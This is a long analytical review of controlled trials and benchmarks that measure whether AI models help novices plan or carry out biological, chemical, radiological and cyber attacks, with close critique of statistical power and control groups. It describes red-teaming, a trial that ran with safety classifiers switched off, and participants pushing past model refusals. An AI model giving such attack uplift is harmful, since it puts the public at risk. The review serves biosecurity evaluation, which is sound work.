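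The same reasoning influenced reviews and release decisions. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found the existing studies immature, but still concluded that current chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. They cited a US national commission that had reached a similar view in January 2024. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta concluded from a finding of "no significant uplift" that there was a low risk that releasing the weights would make chemical or biological attacks more likely.

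A trial this small can rule out only a large effect. The team scores that Mouton and colleagues published imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the chatbots' effect, so the chatbots may have made plans noticeably worse or improved them by nearly a quarter. Because the scores varied so much, RAND had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was at least about 1.4 points, or 40% of the control group's average.

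OpenAI's 25 people per group were not enough either. The study made ten comparisons of accuracy, five for the experts and five for the students. After correcting for those ten, OpenAI would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if GPT-4 raised scores by about one standard deviation. That is a very large improvement, enough for the average participant with GPT-4 to outscore about five in six of the control group. OpenAI recognised the problem and warned that standard statistical methods mainly prevent false alarms, while in this field a missed danger could do far more harm.

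Larger groups would give a more precise score, but we would still not know how much a one-point better plan raises the chance that an attack succeeds. The scoring can also hide improvements. Walsh notes that participants in OpenAI's trial who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, so they could score about as badly as someone who had found nothing. OpenAI had a reason for this rule, because failure at a basic step would stop a real attacker too, but a model that helped people with everything except that step would have looked useless.

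Peppin and colleagues also thought the risk was low because even a perfect plan leaves an attacker without a laboratory, materials or practical skill, an argument that does not depend on the null results. Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), later challenged part of this argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. This case shows that a determined person can succeed, but not how often such people do. Planning trials cannot settle the dispute because their participants do no laboratory work.

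The early trials still deserve some weight. If the chatbots of 2023 had turned amateurs into competent planners, even a trial with 12 teams would probably have detected the change, and so would at least one of Meta's tests in 2024. The results justified the view that these models had not transformed attack planning, but they were not good evidence about smaller effects and provide little evidence about later models.

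### Novices with the models of 2025

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a much larger effect. In the trial, 57 biology novices worked on eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They were right about 5% of the time with search alone and over 17% of the time with several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

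The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy of the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. It labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, and 4.16 also makes most sense as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times that of the control group, a difference of 12 percentage points. This is still a large uplift, and the interval is far from 1, which would mean no effect.

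Only ten of the 57 participants, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight sets. Each alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability largely cancelled out. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI. Ten people can answer enough questions to show clearly that AI helped them, but they are a weak basis for estimating how much it would help novices in general.

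Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the comparison was possible. On one virology test, for example, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and might not have lost with more time. Their baseline scores also came from separate testing, not from the trial.

On most tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices with AI. In molecular biology it scored 49%, against 25% for the novices. People sometimes rejected correct answers or failed to get the best work out of the models, so the trial probably understates how much the models could help someone who used them well or just copied their answers. Novices with AI did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, but a few participants had found questions from that test online.

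AI did not help on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start. The researchers suggest that this removed much of the model's advantage, because participants had to read the paper rather than search for it. If so, AI's benefit on other tasks may come partly from finding the right source, and a comparison with a control group that already has that source will show less uplift. However, this task is weak evidence for that explanation, because part of the instructions was missing by mistake and some models refused to help.

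### Whole plans in four weapons domains

A trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights returned to the planning of complete attacks, with far more people than RAND had. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 participants who for the most part had a little relevant education. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In each of the four domains, they divided people into three groups of about 35 to 49:

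- The control group made a plan with an ordinary search engine.
- The treatment group had an unreleased AI model from the outset.
- The crossover group made a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.

This design measured uplift in two ways. Comparing plans written with the model to plans written without it gave the uplift from starting with AI. Comparing each crossover plan before and after revision gave the uplift from using AI to improve existing work. Blinded technical and operational experts rated every plan and called in another expert when they disagreed widely.

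Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as "material" uplift. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and cover at least 10% of the scale, in both the treatment group and the crossover group. Only the radiological domain met this threshold. Amazon then added training data and filters aimed at this weakness, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when the researchers retested it.

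The experts nevertheless rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in every domain, including 19% of the biological cases and as many as 69% of the chemical ones. Without a control group, the researchers would have reported all four domains as dangerous. By comparing the model with a search engine, they found that good instruction mostly did not lead to clearly better plans than people could make without the model.

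The trial could reliably detect differences of about half a standard deviation before the correction, which makes it much more sensitive than its predecessors. However, its rule for material uplift is strict. In the chemical domain, the operational side of plans improved when people revised them with the model, but this didn't count as material uplift because plans written with AI from the start showed no matching improvement. An attacker needs only one effective way of using a model, so the strict rule makes a negative finding less reassuring, though it makes a positive one more convincing. The rule has some justification here because no group revised its plans without AI on the second day, so part of the crossover group's improvement may have come simply from a second look.

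The planning trial found no material uplift in biology, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a large effect. These results may not conflict, because the trials used different models and measured different things. *LLM Novice Uplift* measured correct answers to difficult questions. The planning trial asked experts whether a whole plan would work, and a single weak step can make a plan fail. A novice can therefore answer many more virology questions correctly and still write a plan that experts consider hopeless. Ratings of whole plans are closer to what P is meant to measure in the risk formula, but they are still guesses about attacks that nobody attempted.

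### Hacking with and without AI

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to run a trial on cyberattacks by people with limited skill. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The AI group used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants tried to complete three simulated attacks from start to finish. The researchers could see whether participants broke into the systems, so they did not need experts to guess whether a plan would work.

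AI raised the share of participants who completed the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among those with technical backgrounds. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The gains in speed were not statistically significant, nor were most estimates for completing a whole attack. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices enough basic skill or motivation to keep going, rather than helping equally with every step.

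An 18-point rise could matter greatly in practice, but a trial of this size can easily miss it. If 20% of novices succeeded without AI, researchers would need about 95 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 38%. RAND had fewer than 80 people with AI across all skill levels. On the harder attacks, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. This result shows that the models did not enable most participants to complete these attacks, but not whether AI got them closer.

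The trial measured the combined effect of the models' abilities and their safety training. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. An attacker using an open-weight model without safety training would not have this problem. The results also don't describe skilled attackers who let AI agents do most of the work, as in the Chinese hacking campaign that Anthropic reported while the trial was under way.

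### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has used trials with novices to decide how strongly to protect its models. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the company's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. This contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Outside accounts of an earlier test, on Claude 3, differ on its design. Peppin and colleagues list it as a comparison with the internet that found "minor uplift" in an unstated number of people, while Gupta and colleagues describe Anthropic's assessment as having no control group. Gupta and colleagues' description is less reliable, because they also say that OpenAI's trial had no control group, when it did.

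Some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. With five people per group, a trial can reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or more, roughly twice the size OpenAI needed. Such trials usually miss real effects, and when they find a significant one they tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large gap reaches significance. A company can still reasonably add protections based on a small trial, since unnecessary protections do less damage than a missed danger, but it should not treat the trial's estimate of the uplift as precise.

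### When search itself contains AI

All of these trials need to define what "the internet" includes, which has become harder because Google now places AI-written overviews in its search results. A participant who never opens a chatbot can still read a language model's answer while searching. If the researchers meant the control group to work without AI, this is contamination, even when everyone follows the rules as they understand them.

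The problem was already visible in January 2024, when OpenAI told its control group that anyone who used AI features in search engines would be disqualified. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, control participants had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI overview. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, blocked language models on the control group's computers and network.

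These restrictions make the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because an attacker in 2026 has no reason to switch the overviews off. The fixed 2023 baseline that Anthropic's safety framework used would restrict a trial's control group further, to the kind of online resources people had that year.

Researchers can only approximate the internet of 2023. They can remove chatbots and AI overviews, but searches will still return many ordinary web pages containing text that people wrote with AI. Participants have changed too. Someone who has used chatbots every day for two years may be out of practice at finding and comparing sources, and may do worse in the control group than they would have in 2023. Web pages written with AI would make the measured uplift slightly too small, while lost search skills would make it too large, and none of the trials separates the two effects.

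The choice can matter a lot, as in the invented example from earlier, where an attacker succeeded 2% of the time with search and 7% with the new model. If AI overviews raised the success rate with search to 4%, a trial using today's search engines would find an uplift of 3 percentage points, and one using search without AI would find 5. The 2-point difference comes from the AI already in search.

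A trial with today's search engines measures what access to the model adds for someone who would otherwise just search the web. A developer might want that figure when deciding whether to offer a chatbot to people who have never used one. A trial with AI-free search measures how much AI has added in total since people had only ordinary web pages. Governments need that figure to judge whether the danger has grown, and it is also closer to what California's definition of catastrophic risk requires.

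Neither version measures how much the developer's model adds for an attacker who already uses a chatbot. In the example, it adds 1 point over the best open-weight model, but a trial against search would show a gain of 3 or 5 points.

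## Laboratory trials against internet search

The planning trials did not show whether AI helps people carry out a plan. Active Site, an American research non-profit, tested this between June and August 2025. It put 153 novices in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. The results of the trial, the largest public one of its kind, came out in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

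People with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques could not take part. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA.

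The researchers told participants what to achieve but left them to find their own methods, work out what the equipment did and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific papers and online textbooks. Active Site blocked chatbots, AI overviews in search results, email and messaging, and let people read forums but not post on them. The 77 people in the AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. In the exit survey, four control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding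 them changed none of the conclusions. Unless many others used AI without reporting it, contamination was too small to affect the conclusions.

### The results

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points.

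The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates had a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which would be roughly 0.1 on a two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap widened to 17 percentage points and was statistically significant. These people are probably better stand-ins for a determined attacker than those who dropped out, but the researchers ran several such tests without correcting for their number. AI probably helped with cell culture, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

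Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the results. In this model, AI made success on a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has 95% probability under the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.3 times, even though fewer people in the AI group completed them. It is above 1 because the model combines results across tasks, including those on which the AI group did better. This assumes that AI affects different laboratory tasks in similar ways, so the estimate is misleading if AI helps with some and hinders others.

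The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last step of molecular cloning. This count overstates the evidence because the steps are not independent, since anyone who never starts a task misses all of its steps. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The eight-week trial was too short to show whether an attacker without a deadline could turn that extra progress into a finished product.

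### What the control group taught

Before the trial, the researchers ran simulations based on a pilot to decide how many people to recruit. The table compares their assumptions with what happened.

| Task | Internet only, assumed | Internet only, actual | With AI, assumed | With AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
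| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners were nearly right about cell culture without AI and far too optimistic about the other two tasks. They also misjudged where AI would help most, assuming it would add 27 points in molecular cloning, much of which people can work out on a computer, and only 5 points in cell culture, which depends on clean technique and a trained eye. In the trial, AI added about 14 points in cell culture and nothing measurable in cloning.

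In a separate survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave lower forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but these were also too high. Because so few people in the control group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial contradicts these forecasts if we measure uplift in percentage points, but not as a ratio. The forecasters expected a gain of 15 points and the planners expected nearly 22, both outside the confidence interval. In relative terms, both groups expected AI to make success a little more than twice as likely, which is within the ratio's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Someone who estimates the risk of an attack by multiplying a novice's chance of success by an AI factor therefore has good reason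 to lower the chance of success, but only weak reason to change the AI factor.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, considers this baseline for novices one of its main benefits. In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he writes that experts had disagreed widely about what untrained people can do in a laboratory. If a later trial finds an uplift of 15 points, researchers can now judge it against a starting level. But the 6.6% applies to these tasks and this deadline, in a laboratory where participants did not have to buy materials or set up a workspace. They also tackled the core tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. The virus they produced is generally considered simpler to make than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial. A novice's chance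 of completing a real project unaided is therefore probably well below 6.6%.

### How much reassurance the trial gives

METR reports that the result surprised most experts and superforecasters, and that several of them lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat, which was sensible. The trial included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and other researchers had found that models greatly improved novices' answers to computer-based biology problems. If those scores had carried over fully to the laboratory, many more than four people would have finished. Active Site's conclusion is similarly limited. It says the data give some confidence that the models had no large effect.

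The trial is much weaker evidence that AI had no effect, or that the effect was too small to matter. Its results are compatible with AI making success on a typical task two and a half times as likely, or making it less likely. The 1.4-fold estimate is the best single figure available, but it would not satisfy a regulator who requires proof of safety.

Righetti also thinks that such trials may understate what AI can do outside them, because they measure the model together with people's skill in using it. For example, two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a model can look at a picture of cells and suggest what is wrong with them. Still, people who used the models more, or uploaded more photographs, were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This counts against the idea that the others just needed to use AI more, but doesn't refute it, because people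 who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for a control group. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Surveying only the control group would have suggested a large and growing uplift from AI.

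### Wrong advice from the models of 2025

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of the participants' conversations with the models. It concentrated on molecular cloning, where the planners had expected AI to help most. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set and choose a method for joining them, and a model can help with both choices without a view of the laboratory.

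In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials, and 12 had completed the task. This suggested that most people knew what to do but lacked the manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested extra pieces of DNA along with the correct ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%.

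The recount changes the explanation for the failures but not the trial's results. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 made a wrong choice on paper, and 17 chose correctly but failed in the laboratory. The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. The 41% probably overstates how well the whole group would have done with correct advice, since people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. These figures cover only the AI group, so we can't tell from them whether people made more wrong choices with the models than they would have with search alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* offers one clue, reporting that people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

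Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and cope much better with badly worded questions. They conclude that a new trial could find a larger uplift. The original trial was already becoming outdated while it ran, since METR counts four new leading models released during those eight weeks. Participants could use two of them, but only near the end: GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for roughly the last week.

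Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of building a major set of biology test questions. Staff were scarcer than money, because four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. He adds that the plan suits only models that a company can withdraw after release, which rules out open-weight models. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than a year, so anyone can probably download one today that is at least as capable as the models in this trial.

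### Why better advice is not a measure of uplift

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests that readers of AI safety tests should ask what researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often a model gives correct advice. Better advice increases uplift only if people ask for it, follow it, could not easily have found it elsewhere, and can do the rest of the work.

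The trial's numbers show how much the last condition matters. Suppose a perfect model had led all 60 people who requested any materials to the right pieces of DNA and the right method. If 41% of them then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the cloning task. That is 32%, against 18% in the control group, an uplift of 14 points. But if, with equally accurate advice, the 31 people who had originally chosen wrongly were only half as likely as the others to succeed at the bench, about 18 people would have completed the task, and the uplift would be between 5 and 6 points.

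The effect on the whole sequence would be smaller still. Only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, so perfect advice on cloning could have raised the share completing all three core tasks to at most 18%, and only if all 14 had also succeeded at the other two tasks. Better models would presumably give better advice on virus production too, but a test of advice can't measure how much that would raise success.

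Rodriguez and colleagues have given good reason to expect more uplift from newer models and to stop using the 2025 result as evidence about them. They have not shown how large the uplift is now, which would require another group of novices and another control group.

### The argument over hands-on knowledge

Many experts have argued that the need for hands-on, or "tacit", knowledge helps prevent misuse by amateurs with good instructions, and some took the trial as confirmation. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common problems takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes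 years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so inexperience is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

Part of their evidence is that about 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a synthetic biology contest, and that American universities awarded more than 130,000 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn the skills. But most of these students have teachers, team-mates and working laboratories, so the numbers are weak evidence of whether someone could learn the skills alone and in secret.

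The trial's control group is better evidence on that point, because its members were taught only safety. More than half of them learned to keep human cells alive, which specialists had expected to be hard without a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic manual skills. But only 12% produced a virus and 7% completed the core tasks, so a project that requires many skills can still be seriously difficult even if each skill seems learnable.

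The clearest sign of benefit from AI came in the task that depended most on manual skill, and the clearest failures came in a task that people could partly solve on a computer. The trial therefore does not support a simple division in which AI supplies the knowledge and manual skill remains the barrier. If manual skill were the only obstacle, correcting the models' advice would not help. Advice was not the only obstacle, because 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices in the cloning task still did not finish it.

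YouTube may partly explain why the uplift was small. Both groups named it as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how an experienced person holds a pipette, which are hard to describe in text. The control group had these videos too, so practical knowledge that people could already get by watching them did not count toward the uplift from AI. The same models might have shown a larger uplift against a control group with only textbooks. Models that watch a novice work and correct mistakes might show a larger uplift even against a control group with YouTube.

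Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. This suggests that inexperience is not the only reason AI helps less with lab work, although the report is not a controlled comparison.

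### Smaller laboratory studies

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found a larger gap among far fewer people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five without it.

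If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in favour of the AI group about a quarter of the time. The gap also shrank when people who had failed tried again. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had completed every stage, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three of the four and two of the three. Romero-Severson and colleagues accurately describe their results as consistent with uplift but too few to establish it.

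The comparator was also unusual because an expert offered brief help when participants in either group got stuck. The control condition was therefore internet search plus occasional advice from a specialist, which probably raised the control group's success rate and reduced the measured benefit of AI. The researchers provided this help so that everyone would reach as many stages as possible and they could see where problems arose. For instance, an earlier version of the system, which used video and voice, kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

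The Los Alamos researchers concluded that the task had been too easy and recommended choosing one that few or no control participants could complete. But if a task is so hard that almost everyone fails even with AI, the trial still cannot detect uplift, as the Active Site trial illustrates. Both studies produced some information by recording how far participants got. The Los Alamos researchers argue that a detailed record of participants' mistakes and how they use the model is more useful than a significance test. That may be true for a developer deciding where to add protections, but a government that needs to know how much the danger has grown still needs a numerical estimate.

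Laboratory work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has received a more alarming interpretation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of tests. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the report as finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". (A wet lab is one where people handle liquids, cells and chemicals.) This is consistent with the Active Site trial, in which some novices with AI succeeded at hard tasks. Some without AI did too, so the quoted finding alone is not evidence of uplift. The Active Site paper also places AISI's work among earlier laboratory studies that had ten participants or fewer, lasted only a short time, or both.

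### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics of the Active Site trial object that it tested novices. An expert can recognise bad advice, ask precise questions and use AI to get past a particular obstacle, so experts may benefit long before novices do. If regulators wait for a trial to show that novices can build viruses, the warning may come years late. Past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and the person behind the American anthrax letters of 2001 was probably a senior biodefence researcher.

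The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder with a virus if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 of them would be among its 200,000 people with biology doctorates. In the risk formula, N would be 1,500 times as large for novices. If AI raised each novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, it would have to raise each expert's by 15 points to add as much expected harm. A 15-point gain for experts is plausible, and no affordable laboratory trial could detect a 0.01-point gain for novices. The calculation assumes that murderous intent is equally common in both groups and that each person makes the same number of attempts, which the historical cases give some reason to doubt.

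METR wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new rather than an established procedure. Experts also differ greatly, so a trial might need to compare each person's work with AI to their own work without it on a matched task.

The control condition would need to change as well. Active Site stopped everyone from emailing, messaging or posting questions, which kept other people's help from affecting the comparison between AI and the internet. Outside the trial, a novice could ask strangers for help under a cover story, and an expert could ask a colleague. A fairer test of what AI adds for an expert would let both groups consult other people and give only one group the model.

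## Human experts and human work as the yardstick

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, its Fable 5 model can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Claims like this are common, and many are true. But "better than experts" could mean better than the average expert or the best one, and the expert might have worked alone or with colleagues, with or without the internet. A comparison with experts also doesn't show what an attacker would have done without the model.

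An expert's score shows how hard a task is. It shows what would have happened without the AI (the counterfactual) only if the attacker is an expert or could have recruited one. Most potential attackers are not experts. In the trial of computer-based biology described earlier, novices with AI scored 6 points higher than experts on a virology test, but 23 points higher than novices did without AI.

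### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known comparison of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and 221 include an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

For the test described in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. SecureBio required them to have at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they had almost six years on average. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

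Virologists then took the test, each answering questions in their stated specialities except any they had helped to write or review (AI Frontiers, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 2025). They could use the internet (Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, 2025). They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test.

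Models have improved since then. SecureBio measured 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed in June and scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Both models scored higher than every virologist who had taken the test. In September, Anthropic reported 55% for Claude Opus 5, 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 59% for Claude Mythos 5. These three scores are too close to rank the models. With an older version of Anthropic's testing software, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, which reverses their order.

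Some published scores cover only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions but leaves out the 172 that need images, and it warns readers not to treat its result as a score on the full test.

### Why the experts scored only 22%

Virologists know more about virology than their score of roughly one in five on the VCT suggests, because an answer counts as correct only if it includes every correct option. Suppose each question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, the virologist would get only 22% of the questions right. A model that judged 90% of the statements correctly would score 59%. The large gap in scores could therefore come from a much smaller gap in knowledge.

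The answer key is also a consensus among a few virologists, so the test measures how well one person or model matches a small panel. SecureBio found that individual experts did this worse than it had expected and that leading models did it surprisingly well. Outside the test, a virologist would often ask colleagues about a difficult problem. A group that could discuss the questions would presumably score above 22%, which would reduce the models' lead.

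Internet access probably helped the virologists less than it would in ordinary work, because SecureBio had removed the questions that a web search could answer. This was a sensible way to test whether models can give answers that are hard to look up, but it means the test probably overstates a model's advantage over search on the full range of laboratory problems.

On other biology tests, the expert score depends heavily on which statistic the developers choose. The table shows expert baselines from two 2025 OpenAI publications, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

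| Test | Statistic used | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Average expert | 22% |
| A separate set of 350 SecureBio virology questions | Average expert | 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Median of 19 scientists | 42% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Consensus of the scientists | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 54% |
| Multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge | Most common expert answer | 80% |

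ProtocolQA is a test of fixing errors in laboratory procedures. A model that scored 48% on the open-ended version would be above the median scientist but below the consensus. The 80th percentile of 12 people is close to the third-best score, so replacing two or three of the scientists could change it noticeably.

How a model compares with experts also depends on the answer format. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, while experts scored 79%. When OpenAI made 108 of the questions open-ended, o3 did better than the other models OpenAI tested but worse than the median scientist.

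### What a high score means for a novice

AI Frontiers concluded from the VCT results that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". It reasoned that only a few hundred people come from top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. In terms of the risk formula, it multiplied the number of possible attackers and assumed that each would be about as likely to succeed as a trained virologist. The laboratory trial described earlier gives good reason to doubt that assumption, since novices with access to o3 and other leading models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without AI.

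AI Frontiers also points out that some companies' thresholds for concern are now higher than a virologist would score, and takes this as evidence that the thresholds are too high. The same fact is at least as good evidence that the test covers only part of what makes a virologist dangerous. A chatbot that scores 58% still needs someone to do the laboratory work of growing a virus, which a virologist who scores 22% can do.

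A beginner also has to ask the right question. In the VCT, an expert has already picked out the relevant details of the failed experiment and described them in technical language. SecureBio accepts part of this objection, but replies that tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of needing an experienced colleague's advice. This is plausible for a patient beginner, but the VCT does not test whether it happens.

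Novices also have to notice when the advice is wrong. Anthropic had specialists and non-specialists try to get Mythos 5.1 to help them with weapons. Some of the model's quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some of its doses were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic gives no rates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

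### The value of an early warning

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If a model cannot answer virologists' questions, it probably cannot help a beginner with the same problems. Ho and Berg therefore regard poor results on biology tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and strong results as highly ambiguous. They give more weight to the VCT than to other tests because it is difficult and covers practical knowledge that is hard to find. They also think Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 when the company could not rule out a serious risk.

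Question-based tests are also quicker than a laboratory trial with novices, which takes months. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week before its release and ran four question-based tests, along with several other assessments.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT. However, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety did not publish the test until 14 months later, so its first warning came late. The expert score is now of little use as a warning because the leading models all score far above it. Anthropic still counts 22.1% as the point at which a model's performance becomes notable, but the company can no longer use that threshold to judge whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

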